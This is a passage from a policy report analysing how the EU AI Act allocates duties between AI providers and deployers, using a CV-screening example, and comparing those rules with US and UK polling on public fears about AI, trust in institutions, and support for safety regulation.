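Some providers can avoid the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics such as performance at work, are never exempt.

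The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement, but providers no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons for treating a system as exempt. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. A rejected job applicant who wondered why a hiring tool was exempt would have less information.

### Makers of general-purpose models

Articles 51 to 56 cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which people can use for many tasks. Their makers often don't know how customers will use them, so these rules apply to the model before anyone has chosen a use.

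Every maker must document its model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their makers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

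This part of the Act comes closest to what AI researchers usually mean by safety. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists four risks that model makers should always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of the model. Loss of control is largely about misalignment, which makes it a design concern. The weapons and cyberattack risks are about misuse, but the code mostly calls for model makers to reduce them through safeguards.

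The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", so a regulator could in principle argue that it covers millions of people losing the habit of thinking for themselves. The duty to address that risk would still fall on the company that made the model, which can change how the model behaves but cannot decide whether a school lets pupils write every essay with it.

### Bans on particular uses

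Article 5 is the best evidence against premise 2, because it prohibits certain practices however well the technology works. Since February 2025 it has banned:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
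- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images online or from security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer sensitive characteristics such as political opinions or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions.

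Some of these bans, such as the one on emotion recognition, rest partly on doubts about whether the technology works. But a social score could be perfectly accurate and still be illegal, and there would be no reason to forbid it in a law concerned only with model safety.

The bans in Article 5 are narrow, however, and most of what people do with AI at work or at home falls outside them. The ban on manipulation applies only when the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. A companion chatbot that gradually replaces a man's friends might meet that test, but somebody would have to show how it changed his behaviour and what harm followed.

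### Where the Act mentions dependence and power

Article 14 contains the Act's clearest reference to overreliance. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows that a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

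This wording covers even caseworkers who approve every score from an error-free system without looking. But the duty is to enable awareness, and a caseworker can be well aware of a tendency and still have three minutes for each case and a manager who expects agreement. The Act sets no minimum time per decision and doesn't require staff to practise doing the work without the software.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this provision, concludes that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also examines how hard a duty of awareness would be to enforce. The deployer controls much of the context, including workload, incentives and what happens to staff who disagree with the software.

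Dependence and power also appear in Article 7, which allows the Commission to add new high-risk uses to Annex III. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page, the Commission must consider how far people depend on the AI system's outcome, particularly where it is "not reasonably possible to opt-out". It must also consider whether there is an imbalance of power between them and the deployer, or whether they are vulnerable because of factors such as age, knowledge or economic circumstances.

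Both criteria describe the benefits applicant well, but "dependent" here means someone who needs the benefit and has to accept the computer's decision to get it. That is closer to a concern about control than to worries about losing skills or judgement. The list does not mention organisations that can no longer do without their software.

The Commission can add a use to the Act's high-risk list only if it falls within the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. Systems for that use must then meet the same requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and oversight as every other high-risk system. An imbalance of power can be a reason to add a use, but most of the resulting duties do not reduce that imbalance.

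Public worry can also count, because the Commission must consider whether a system has "given rise to significant concerns" about likely harm, as shown, for example, by reports or documented allegations. This is a limited legal version of premise 4, covering only concerns about harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### One CV-screening tool, from maker to rejected applicant

Suppose a software company designs a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and first sells it in 2028, when the high-risk rules for hiring will apply. A supermarket chain buys it. A woman applies to be a shift manager, the tool ranks her 140th out of 200, and a recruiter who reads only the top 30 CVs rejects her.

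The company is the provider. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that Annex III expressly covers systems for analysing and filtering job applications, including CV screening. The company can't use the Article 6 exemption, because ranking people by their likely performance is profiling. Having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't help either, since a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences that decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The company must therefore test the tool for bias, document it, design it for human oversight and assess its conformity, then attach the CE mark and register it.

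The supermarket is the deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists its duties. It must follow the company's instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the company and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. These are real duties on use, but several amount to using the product as its maker intended. The supermarket can also decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures.

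The supermarket does not have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, that duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A city that used the same tool to hire caseworkers would have to describe who might be affected, what could go wrong, who would oversee the tool and how people could complain. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page bases the distinction on the public nature of such services, but a job applicant has about as much at stake with either employer.

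Article 27 requires the city to send the results of its assessment to the authorities, but not to consult the people affected or to drop the system if the results are bad. Amsterdam went further than the article requires by consulting its Participation Council.

The rejected applicant can ask the supermarket for an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right applies when a decision is based on a high-risk system's output, significantly affects a person and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The supermarket must clearly explain the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the Commission's original proposal contained no such rights. The consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right to explanation,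 and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority if she thinks someone has broken the Act. But the Act does not entitle her to have a person read her CV again, or to apply without being ranked. Data protection law may give her a right to human intervention if the decision was fully automated, but the supermarket would presumably reply that its recruiter made the decision. If every large employer in her town uses the same tool, she may receive an explanation from each of them without getting an interview.

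The table below shows which kinds of concern each duty addresses in this case. The classification is a matter of judgement, and "partly" covers a wide range of extents.

| Duty | Who has it | Design | Deployment | Dependence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality, accuracy, robustness and security (Articles 10 and 15) | Software company | Yes | No | No | No |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Software company | Yes | Partly, through foreseeable misuse | No | No |
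| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Software company | Yes | No | Partly, through automation bias | Partly, through the ability to override |
| Documentation and conformity assessment (Articles 11 and 43) | Software company | Yes | No | No | Partly, because authorities can inspect the records |
| Trained overseers, monitoring and suspension (Article 26) | Supermarket | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
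| Telling applicants about the tool (Article 26) | Supermarket | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | A public employer, but not the supermarket | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Explanation of the decision (Article 86) | Supermarket | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work (Article 5) | Both | No | Yes | No | Partly |

The Act covers dependence least. If the supermarket dismisses its experienced recruiters and later finds that nobody can judge a CV without the tool, it has probably not broken the Act, as long as someone with adequate training still oversees the rankings.

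The supermarket's duties change if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs instead of buying a specialised tool. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must normally help by supplying documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A supermarket manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot may not know that these rules apply.

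### What the 2026 amendments changed

None of the high-risk duties in the example apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the package took effect on 27 July, three days after publication. Duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and benefits, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, although the Act required guidelines by February 2026.

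The delay covers deployers' duties as well as providers', so it doesn't shift the Act's emphasis towards design. But it leaves unclear how much use people affected by AI decisions can make of their right to an explanation before December 2027, when the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the right took effect.

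The treatment of older systems fits premise 2 better. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The company can keep selling new copies of the same model. If the CV tool had gone on sale in 2027, a supermarket could start using it in 2029 and, on a plain reading of the text, neither company would have the high-risk duties. Using the tool to rank applicants for thousands more jobs would not trigger those duties, but a significant redesign would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without a redesign, so the rules would eventually cover an older fraud score.

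The amendments also weakened the duty on *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It matters for dependence because it applies to all providers and deployers, including those whose systems are not high-risk. Previously they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development" of it, but need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers said the stricter version was unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for small companies. The Commission and national governments must provide examples and support. An employer could plausibly comply by offering a short online course, even if its staff learned little from it.

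The amendments acknowledge that deployers can also cause bias, and allow them to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when this is necessary to detect and correct it. The supermarket could use such data to check whether its rankings disadvantage a minority, although the text expressly creates no obligation to do so.

The clearest move towards regulating use is a new ban on "nudification" apps, which create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It applies from 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material unless it has reasonable safeguards, which could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A deployer breaks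 the ban only by using a system to make such material.

Lawmakers addressed this deployment concern largely through design. They had a practical reason, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home is therefore not a deployer. Criminal law may apply to him, but the AI Act can prevent the harm only through the company whose product he used. Better design would meet much of the concern here, which counts against premise 3.

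The exclusion of personal use is a bigger problem for dependence. When someone relies on a chatbot for companionship or every decision, the only organisation that might count as deploying it is the company that runs it. The maker must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and must follow the rules for general-purpose models, and Article 5 forbids seriously harmful manipulation. None of these rules covers ordinary reliance that grows over months.

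### Who gets to decide

Some critics think the Act shifts control mainly to private companies. In a 2021 analysis of the Commission's proposal, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. These are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, and companies can take part in them more easily than consumer groups can. A standards body writing rules for hiring tools might have to decide how large a difference in rankings between men and women is acceptable, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

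The CV example supports part of this criticism. The software company defines the tool's intended purpose, assesses its conformity and decides which oversight measures the supermarket should adopt. A company whose tool did not profile people could also decide that the tool was exempt. Public authorities mostly get involved later, if something looks wrong. However, the 2026 amendments strengthen public oversight of certain systems, including those built by the maker of the underlying general-purpose model, by giving the Commission's AI Office the power to investigate, inspect premises and impose fines.

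Defenders of the Act can reply that calling it a law about design is misleading, because it sorts systems by use. The same ranking technique is high-risk when it sorts job applicants and almost unregulated when it sorts recipes. Legislators made that choice after public debate, banned some uses, and required deployers to supervise others. The Act also allows member states to pass laws that protect workers better, so a country could require human review of every rejected CV. Surveys can help to show whether the public would sort uses in the same way.

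The reply is correct about the Act's criteria for regulating a system. It is less convincing about the duties that follow, because most of the duties for high-risk systems concern the quality of the product and whether people operate it as intended. Premise 2 is therefore a reasonable description of the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but it is wrong about the bans and understates what public bodies must do. The supermarket must use an accurate, well-documented ranking tool with a trained person in charge, but it can still decide by itself that nobody will read the other 170 CVs.

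## National polls on what people fear, whom they trust and what they want done

Pollsters can't ask the public about the 170 unread CVs, because hardly anyone outside the supermarket will ever hear about them. Instead, pollsters ask about AI in general, often by showing people a list of possible harms and recording which ones worry them. Premise 1, the claim that most public concern is about deployment, dependence and control, relies heavily on these answers.

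Polls in the United States and Britain between late 2025 and October 2026 support the premise fairly well when respondents compare harms. But when they rate each harm separately, design concerns score about as high as any others.

### Twenty harms and 52,000 Americans

Anthropic (2026), the AI company that develops the chatbot Claude, commissioned the largest of these polls. It calls the survey the Anthropic Public Record and plans to repeat it. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025 for this first edition. YouGov drew a separate sample in each state and weighted the results to match the population on age, gender, education and race. The margin of error is 0.6 percentage points nationally but reaches 9.1 points in the smallest states.

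Anthropic gave people a list of 20 possible harms, asked which ones concerned them personally, and then asked how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64% of people, cognitive dependency 56%, and misinformation 52%. Anthropic explains cognitive dependency as AI leaving people unable to think for themselves. Each of the other 17 harms worried between a quarter and half of people.

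Criminal use and surveillance were also among the more common fears. People mentioned both, and terrorism, more often than AI "going rogue", a fear of misalignment. Rogue AI came last of all the harms, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

Anthropic counted as worried everyone who chose at least the second point on the scale, "somewhat worried", so the 64% includes people whose concern about jobs is mild. If it had counted only the most worried people, the order might have been different.

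Job loss was the top fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state. Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more likely to worry about it than those who had not gone beyond high school. People who used AI at work every day worried less (54%) than people who did not use it at all (70%). Anthropic suggests that daily users may have learned to work alongside AI or seen its limitations. If the second explanation is right, this fear would grow as AI improved and the limitations that reassure people disappeared.

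### Sorting the harms into four kinds

The sorting of harms in the table into design, deployment, dependence and control concerns is this report's, not Anthropic's. The table covers the seven harms that Anthropic's announcement discusses by name, and the last column gives another reasonable way to classify each one.

| Harm | Share worried | Main classification | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 64% | Deployment: employers replace staff with AI that works | Control: staff have no say in the decision |
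| Cognitive dependency | 56% | Dependence: people stop thinking for themselves | Design: companies build chatbots that encourage reliance |
| Misinformation | 52% | Deployment: people use AI to spread falsehoods | Design: AI gets facts wrong |
| Criminal use | Under 50% | Deployment: criminals misuse AI | Design: models lack safeguards |
| Surveillance | Under 50% | Control: nobody can check those who are watching | Deployment: AI should not have this use |
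| Terrorism | Under 50% | Deployment: terrorists misuse AI | Design: models lack safeguards |
| AI "going rogue" | 27% | Design: models pursue goals nobody intended | Control: nobody can restrain the companies that build them |

Under the main classification, four of the seven harms are deployment concerns, and each of the other kinds has one. None of the three harms that worry a majority is a design concern. This supports premise 1.

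But the count changes easily with how the harms are classified. If people who worry about misinformation are thinking of chatbots that invent facts, there are two design concerns, and one of them worries a majority. If criminal use and terrorism also count as design concerns, because a well-built model would refuse to help, there are four design concerns and only one deployment concern.

A good reason not to go that far is that someone who is afraid of scammers is afraid of people, even if a safeguard in the model would stop the scam. What people fear matters for premise 1, and what would relieve the fear matters for premise 3. The doubt about misinformation is harder to resolve because "misinformation" covers both lies and mistakes.

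Reclassifying the concerns would change the top of the ranking less than it would change the count. Job loss can't sensibly be classed as a design concern, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is a better substitute for an employee. Cognitive dependency would be a design concern only if fears were classified by their cause rather than by what people are afraid of.

The count also depends on how the pollster divides harms into list items. Anthropic listed terrorism separately from other criminal use, but it could have combined them. A pollster that listed wrong medical advice, wrong legal advice and biased hiring as separate harms would have recorded more design concerns, even if people's opinions were the same.

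### Who fears dependence

To find out whether people who fear cognitive dependency are already dependent, Anthropic also asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About one in five of the 56% who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about one in three of the 44% who did not worry.

About a quarter of Americans would miss AI badly, including roughly 11% of all Americans who worry about depending on it and 15% who do not. Worry also falls with use, from 62% of people who never use AI at work to 46% of those who use it there daily. Anthropic concludes that people mostly fear something they have not yet experienced.

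Several explanations fit these numbers. People who fear dependence may avoid AI for that reason, in which case the fear helps prevent dependence. People may also be worried on behalf of others. A teacher who can easily write without AI, for example, may worry that pupils will never learn to. The Decoder reports that concern about dependency is highest in fields such as education and arts and design, at 61%, and lowest among construction workers, at 39%.

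The question about disruption doesn't measure the ability to think, either. An accountant whose software stopped working could have a terrible week with her judgement intact, while a student could lose his chatbot, not mind, and still be unable to plan an essay. Anthropic's result is good evidence that the fear doesn't come mainly from personal reliance, but it does little to show that the fear is mistaken.

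The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Of all adults surveyed, 30% said that using chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said it hurt. For creativity, 21% said it helped and 11% said it hurt. Only about half of the adults used chatbots, so the 11% amounts to more than a fifth of users. People who lose a skill gradually may not notice, so self-reports are poor evidence either for or against dependence.

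Whether the harm has arrived matters little for premise 1, because people can be concerned about the future. It matters more for premise 4, because a lawmaker who wants to answer only well-founded concerns would need better evidence than a poll of people who mostly haven't experienced the problem.

### Harmful people, rogue agents and human survival

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents, programs that act without step-by-step instructions. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and agents for 33%. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. The results were published on 30 September 2026, after public warnings about rogue agents. Quinnipiac University Poll normally interviews more than 1,000 people by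 telephone, dialling numbers at random.

The choice is between one form of misuse and one form of misalignment. It leaves out errors, bias and security flaws, which are design concerns, as well as job loss and dependence. The 19-point gap therefore supports premise 1 on an important comparison but does not test the whole premise.

In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. This is compatible with 52% worrying more about human misuse. The two figures add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of respondents must have held both views. The survival question did not specify how the threat would arise, and some people may have been imagining a war between countries with AI weapons.

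The 73% is harder to reconcile with the 27% who worried about rogue AI in Anthropic's survey. The warnings that preceded Quinnipiac's poll could explain part of the difference. But when YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults online in December 2025, as Anthropic's survey was finishing, 75% were already concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Britons may differ from Americans, but the wording of the questions seems a likelier explanation.

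Anthropic's respondents chose from 20 harms the ones that concerned them personally, while respondents to the other two polls only had to say whether a single danger was possible. Anthropic's figure alone would suggest that only a minority of people worry about catastrophe, and the other two alone would suggest that nearly everyone does.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings in September 2026, suggests that the warnings had some effect on the mood in Britain. In the United States, concern about AI in general was more partisan than concern about jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Anthropic had found a gap of only five points between the parties on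 job loss.

### What "human control" means to a truck driver

An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked what the US government should prioritise. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. AP-NORC surveys a standing panel and adjusts the answers to match the adult population. Its *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) includes how people voted in 2024 among the characteristics it adjusts for.

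"Human control" could mean at least three things: preventing a model from acting on its own (a design matter), having a caseworker rather than software decide whether someone gets a benefit (a deployment matter), or having voters rather than a few companies decide what happens with AI.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job loss, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down I-35 day and night, loading and unloading. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI goes.

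His first worry is almost purely about deployment, because the trucks he imagines work perfectly. The film is about machines turning on people, which is a design concern, and his last remark is about power. A poll that allows only one answer would count him as worried about jobs, while one with a separate question for each fear would count him several times.

The AP-NORC poll also found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. Eight months earlier, 63% had told Pew "too quickly", so this opinion appears to have been steady. Neither pollster asked what AI was moving too fast for, so respondents might have meant that companies skip safety tests, or that truck drivers won't have time to retrain.

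### Errors and leaks worry people too

The evidence hardest to reconcile with premise 1 comes from polls that ask about accuracy. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs an annual survey of people aged 16 and over. In the survey covering November 2025 to March 2026, 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, which is clearly a concern about design. That is higher than the 64% of Americans who worried about job loss, although the countries and questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

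Distrust of AI's output also keeps people from using it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025) reports that 38% named this as the main barrier to adoption, more than named any other factor. Ipsos polled 3,727 UK adults for the Tony Blair Institute between 30 May and 4 June 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. But people's reasons for not using AI may differ from their reasons for fearing it. A nurse might avoid chatbots because they make mistakes, but worry mainly that her hospital will use one to decide how many nurses it needs.

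American opinion is similar. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, 76% said they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction*. Some were presumably thinking of wrong answers, and others of the companies that make AI.

Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* reports on online interviews with 1,427 British adults from 12 to 15 December 2025. A fifth of them used AI for legal, financial or personal advice. Within that group, more people were concerned about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions (75%) than about the accuracy of the results (60%).

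The 15-point difference supports premise 1, and it comes from people with some experience of the product. But there were only about 300 of them, and their concern about judgement could partly be a concern about accuracy. Someone who thinks AI gives bad financial advice has a reason to want a person to make the critical decisions.

Privacy is even harder to classify. In the Pew survey, 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* finds that British worries centre on privacy and trust. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of privacy and security concerns.

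A chatbot that leaks medical questions to hackers has a design flaw. But if a company keeps those questions and uses them to sell insurance, people may object to that use and the power it gives the company, even if its security is excellent. Pew's word "secure" suggests leaks, but people who limit their use could easily have both problems in mind. If all privacy worries counted as design concerns, premise 1 would look considerably weaker.

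Other objections fit none of the four kinds. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and their reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). These people are worried about the resources needed to run AI, whatever its use. Making the models safer would not lower electricity bills, so this supports the broader complaint about safety regulation but not premise 1 as worded.

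### Worry about society and worry about oneself

Many people expect AI to harm the country more than it harms them. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of opinion studies in the United States and Britain, found that more people worry about overall employment than about their own livelihoods, and that many hold mixed or inconsistent views.

Newer surveys fit this pattern. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic impact, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that only one in three adults thought AI could put their own job at risk, though nearly half of those under 50 did. In the Pew survey, 40% of Americans expected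 AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves.

One possible reason is that people get their views about society from the news. Nearly six in ten of the King's respondents agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Few of them can have had their own evidence for that share or that timeline. They may have been expressing a general unease that would lead them to agree with many gloomy predictions.

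In the Pew survey, 19% of respondents were unsure how AI would affect them personally and 16% were unsure whether its pace was right. Pew let people say they were unsure, but a poll without that option may record guesses as opinions. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare, which makes it difficult to tell a lasting opinion from a reaction to recent news.

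Worrying about other people's jobs is as serious as worrying about one's own, and this concern may be reaching the wider political agenda. ONS, Britain's official statistics office, found that 54% of adults in June 2026 considered employment an important issue facing the country, up from 41% a year earlier and 31% the year before that. The Work Foundation, a research group at Lancaster University, thinks AI has added to this concern, but it also points to redundancies and stagnating wages.

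Experience with AI doesn't reliably reduce people's worry about it. Anthropic's heaviest users, the 6% who used AI every day both at work and at home, worried less than others about every harm on the list, but most of them also liked new technology and might have worried less anyway. In the Pew survey, younger adults used chatbots more than older ones, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

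Views in the United States and Britain are also not typical of the rest of the world. The literature review *What does the public think about AI* found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across all the countries.

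South Koreans use the same kinds of models as everyone else, so the technology's properties can't explain much of that gap. Differences in what people expect governments and employers to do with AI might explain more. Those expectations are about deployment and control, which gives premise 1 mild support, but general optimism about technology would produce the same pattern.

### Whom people trust with AI

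Polls that list possible harms rarely include an item such as "a few companies will have too much power", so the best polling evidence on concern about who controls AI comes from questions about trust. Anthropic asked Americans whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. 15% trusted AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

People in Britain are not much more trusting. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for Nesta, an innovation charity. In the poll, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. The table lists the main figures.

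| Who | Where and when | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | US, late 2025 | 15% trust them to make decisions about AI | Anthropic |
| Leaders of AI companies | US, September 2026 | 24% have some or a lot of trust; 74% have little or none | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| US companies | US, February 2026 | 59% have little or no confidence that they will develop and use AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues |
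| Large technology companies | UK, late 2025 | 51% do not trust them to act in the public interest | Global Government Forum |
| Federal government | US, late 2025 | 20% trust it to make decisions about AI | Anthropic |
| US government | US, February 2026 | 67% have little or no confidence that it will regulate AI effectively | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Public sector | UK, 2025 | 40% trust it to use AI responsibly | Horton |
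| Independent experts | US, late 2025 | 43% trust them to make decisions about AI | Anthropic |

Someone may distrust an AI company because she thinks it builds products carelessly, not because she worries about control, and Pew's question about developing and using AI "responsibly" would capture both concerns. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the big AI firms, which is vaguer still because it could reflect almost any complaint. Anthropic's question is more useful here because it is about who should make the decisions.

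Two Pew surveys give the clearest evidence that confidence in AI regulation depends partly on who holds power. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacked it. The technology had changed for everyone, but the parties moved in opposite directions, so many people must have been judging who was in charge.

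This distrust complicates premise 4. In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans, including 68% of Republicans, wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. A law that gives officials more power over AI would respond to one concern about control and might create another. More people trust independent experts than any company or government, but still not a majority.

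### What people want done

Anthropic asked people what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest and let them choose up to three answers. The most common choice, at 47%, was to make AI companies legally liable for harm. Putting safety before growth came second, at 44%. Fewer people chose powerful independent watchdogs (29%) or a slower pace of development for the sake of safety (27%).

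Support is far higher when respondents don't have to choose between remedies. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Ninety-one percent said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

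The Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025 solely about AI regulation, and its associate director, Imogen Parker, described the results for Global Government Forum. Of those polled, 89% wanted AI products held back until they were proved safe. The same share thought it important that regulation be independent, and only 1% said it was not at all important. In addition, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 85% wanted the government or regulators to be able to remove harmful tools from public access.

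These people valued independence partly because they doubted the government's motives. In the same poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports the 89% as support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, which goes further than calling independent regulation important. People who approve of independent regulation may disagree about how much power the regulator should have.

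Some popular remedies have nothing to do with safety. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* found that 47% of Britons would support a tax on work done by AI and 20% would oppose it. The idea behind such a tax is that AI does the work well enough to replace someone. The tax also divides people more than safety does. Between 55% and 58% of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters supported it, compared with 38% of Conservative voters and 34% of Reform UK voters.

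Sponsors can influence such results, because they decide which remedies to ask about and which answers to publicise. Each of the four sponsors here drew attention to a problem that its preferred policy would help to solve. Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent safety testing for the most advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues for stronger regulation, and Parker used its poll to call for AI to be "safe before sale". The Tony Blair Institute published its finding about untrustworthy output in a report subtitled *Building public trust to accelerate AI adoption*.

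A sponsor's interest in the results doesn't make a poll's figures false. Established polling firms did the fieldwork for Anthropic and the Tony Blair Institute, and Anthropic published a finding that hardly anyone trusts companies like itself. Quinnipiac University's poll result also closely matches the Ada Lovelace Institute's. The sponsor's interest is a bigger problem when only one organisation has asked a question, as with Anthropic's list of harms.

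### Why the demand for safety matters

Large majorities want safety standards and testing, which are roughly what the AI Act requires of providers. The public evidently disagrees with a simple reading of the four-premise argument, on which rules about how companies build AI don't address people's worries because those worries are about how others use it.

People may mean more by "safe" than model safety. That would help explain the 89% who want AI products "proved to be safe", but it explains less of Quinnipiac's result, because Quinnipiac asked about standards for companies that develop AI. A respondent would have to read that question quite broadly to include a city's decision to investigate people on benefits.

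It is also easy to agree with safety in a poll, since few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose it. When people could pick no more than three remedies, only 44% chose "safety over growth", though that still put it second, well ahead of the watchdogs in third place. The British and American questions both mentioned that safety might slow things down, which gave people some reason to say no, but neither named a more painful consequence, such as waiting years for a useful medical tool.

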